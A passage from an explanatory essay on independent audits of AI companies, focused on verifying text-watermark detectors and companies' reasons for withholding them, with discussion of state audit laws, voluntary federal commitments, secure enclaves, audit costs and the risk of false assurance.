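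AVERI would need to manage its own conflicts of interest. The Decoder reported that AVERI's $7.5 million in funding came partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage worked at OpenAI until October 2024, so he should stay out of any audit of OpenAI's decision to shelve the watermark in summer 2024.

The existing pilot audits concern other risks, not a company's reasons for withholding a tool. Brundage and colleagues count a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first audits at the lowest level of assurance they define. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work before it released its gpt-oss models. Both reviews show that companies will let outsiders check some of their safety claims.

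New laws will increase the demand for auditors, but they don't cover text detectors. California dropped third-party auditing from SB 53 before it passed, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to Carahsoft. But the Illinois law, like those of California and New York, covers only the most severe harms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An audit under the Illinois law could include weapons classifiers but is unlikely to include text detectors.

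Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws, one to develop standards for auditors and one to create a public register and bar unregistered auditors from working. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) still find in *Trust but Verify* that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

A voluntary federal agreement may produce audits sooner. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies could easily show confidence in their stated reasons for withholding tools by having the auditors examine those reasons.

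### Leaks, cost and false assurance

One objection is that an audit could leak the watermark key. The auditor doesn't need the key, because the company can run the detector on its own computers and return the scores. Thousands of scores could still help someone learn which words the key favours, so the auditor might have to work on the company's premises or on a device the company monitors. But a company that watches the auditor's screen can also see the test texts, so the test is no longer blind.

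Secure enclaves, parts of a processor that keep data hidden even from the computer's owner, could solve both problems. The company would enter its key, the auditor would enter the texts, and only the totals would come out. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this kind of evaluation, which protects both sides' data, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

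Another possibility is a standing intermediary, such as the central verifier Puccetti suggests. A trusted authority would run it, passing a text to each participating company's detector and reporting the answers. The authority could mix test passages in with ordinary queries and measure error rates all year without holding any keys. It would also notice if a company changed its detector after an audit, because the same passages would start to get different verdicts.

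Cost is a stronger objection for small developers than for large ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the second level $1 million or more. Those figures are for audits of frontier AI systems, and an audit of one detector would probably be cheaper. Latham & Watkins reports that Illinois will require audits for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that threshold. Small developers could share a set of test texts or skip the decision audit.

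False assurance is the most serious of these objections. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals after auditors approved their books, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on auditors who depend on a few large clients for most of their income. They also describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less. An AI company could exploit the same gap by advertising a good technical audit as proof that it had acted on principle.

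Who pays the auditors and where they work both affect this risk. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the company to pay for audits at the third level. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that embedding auditors among a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The audit report should state the exact claim, the watermark version and the date, and it should expire when the company changes the watermark or the detector.

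Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses, without good justification, to hand over evidence, and they cite financial auditing standards as a precedent. Under those standards, however, an auditor who lacks evidence usually qualifies an opinion or declines to give one, which is milder than assuming the worst. The milder rule suits decision audits better, since even a principled company may want to keep a revenue forecast confidential. The auditor should still publish a list of what the company refused to provide.

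Audits also need consequences. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, thinks outside testing alone won't make the most advanced models safe. Under the Code, if an audit showed that a text detector was reliable on long passages, a regulator could already argue that the company no longer had grounds to restrict its use on them. But the Code doesn't prohibit a company from welcoming its detector's unreliability, so a decision audit has no such legal effect.
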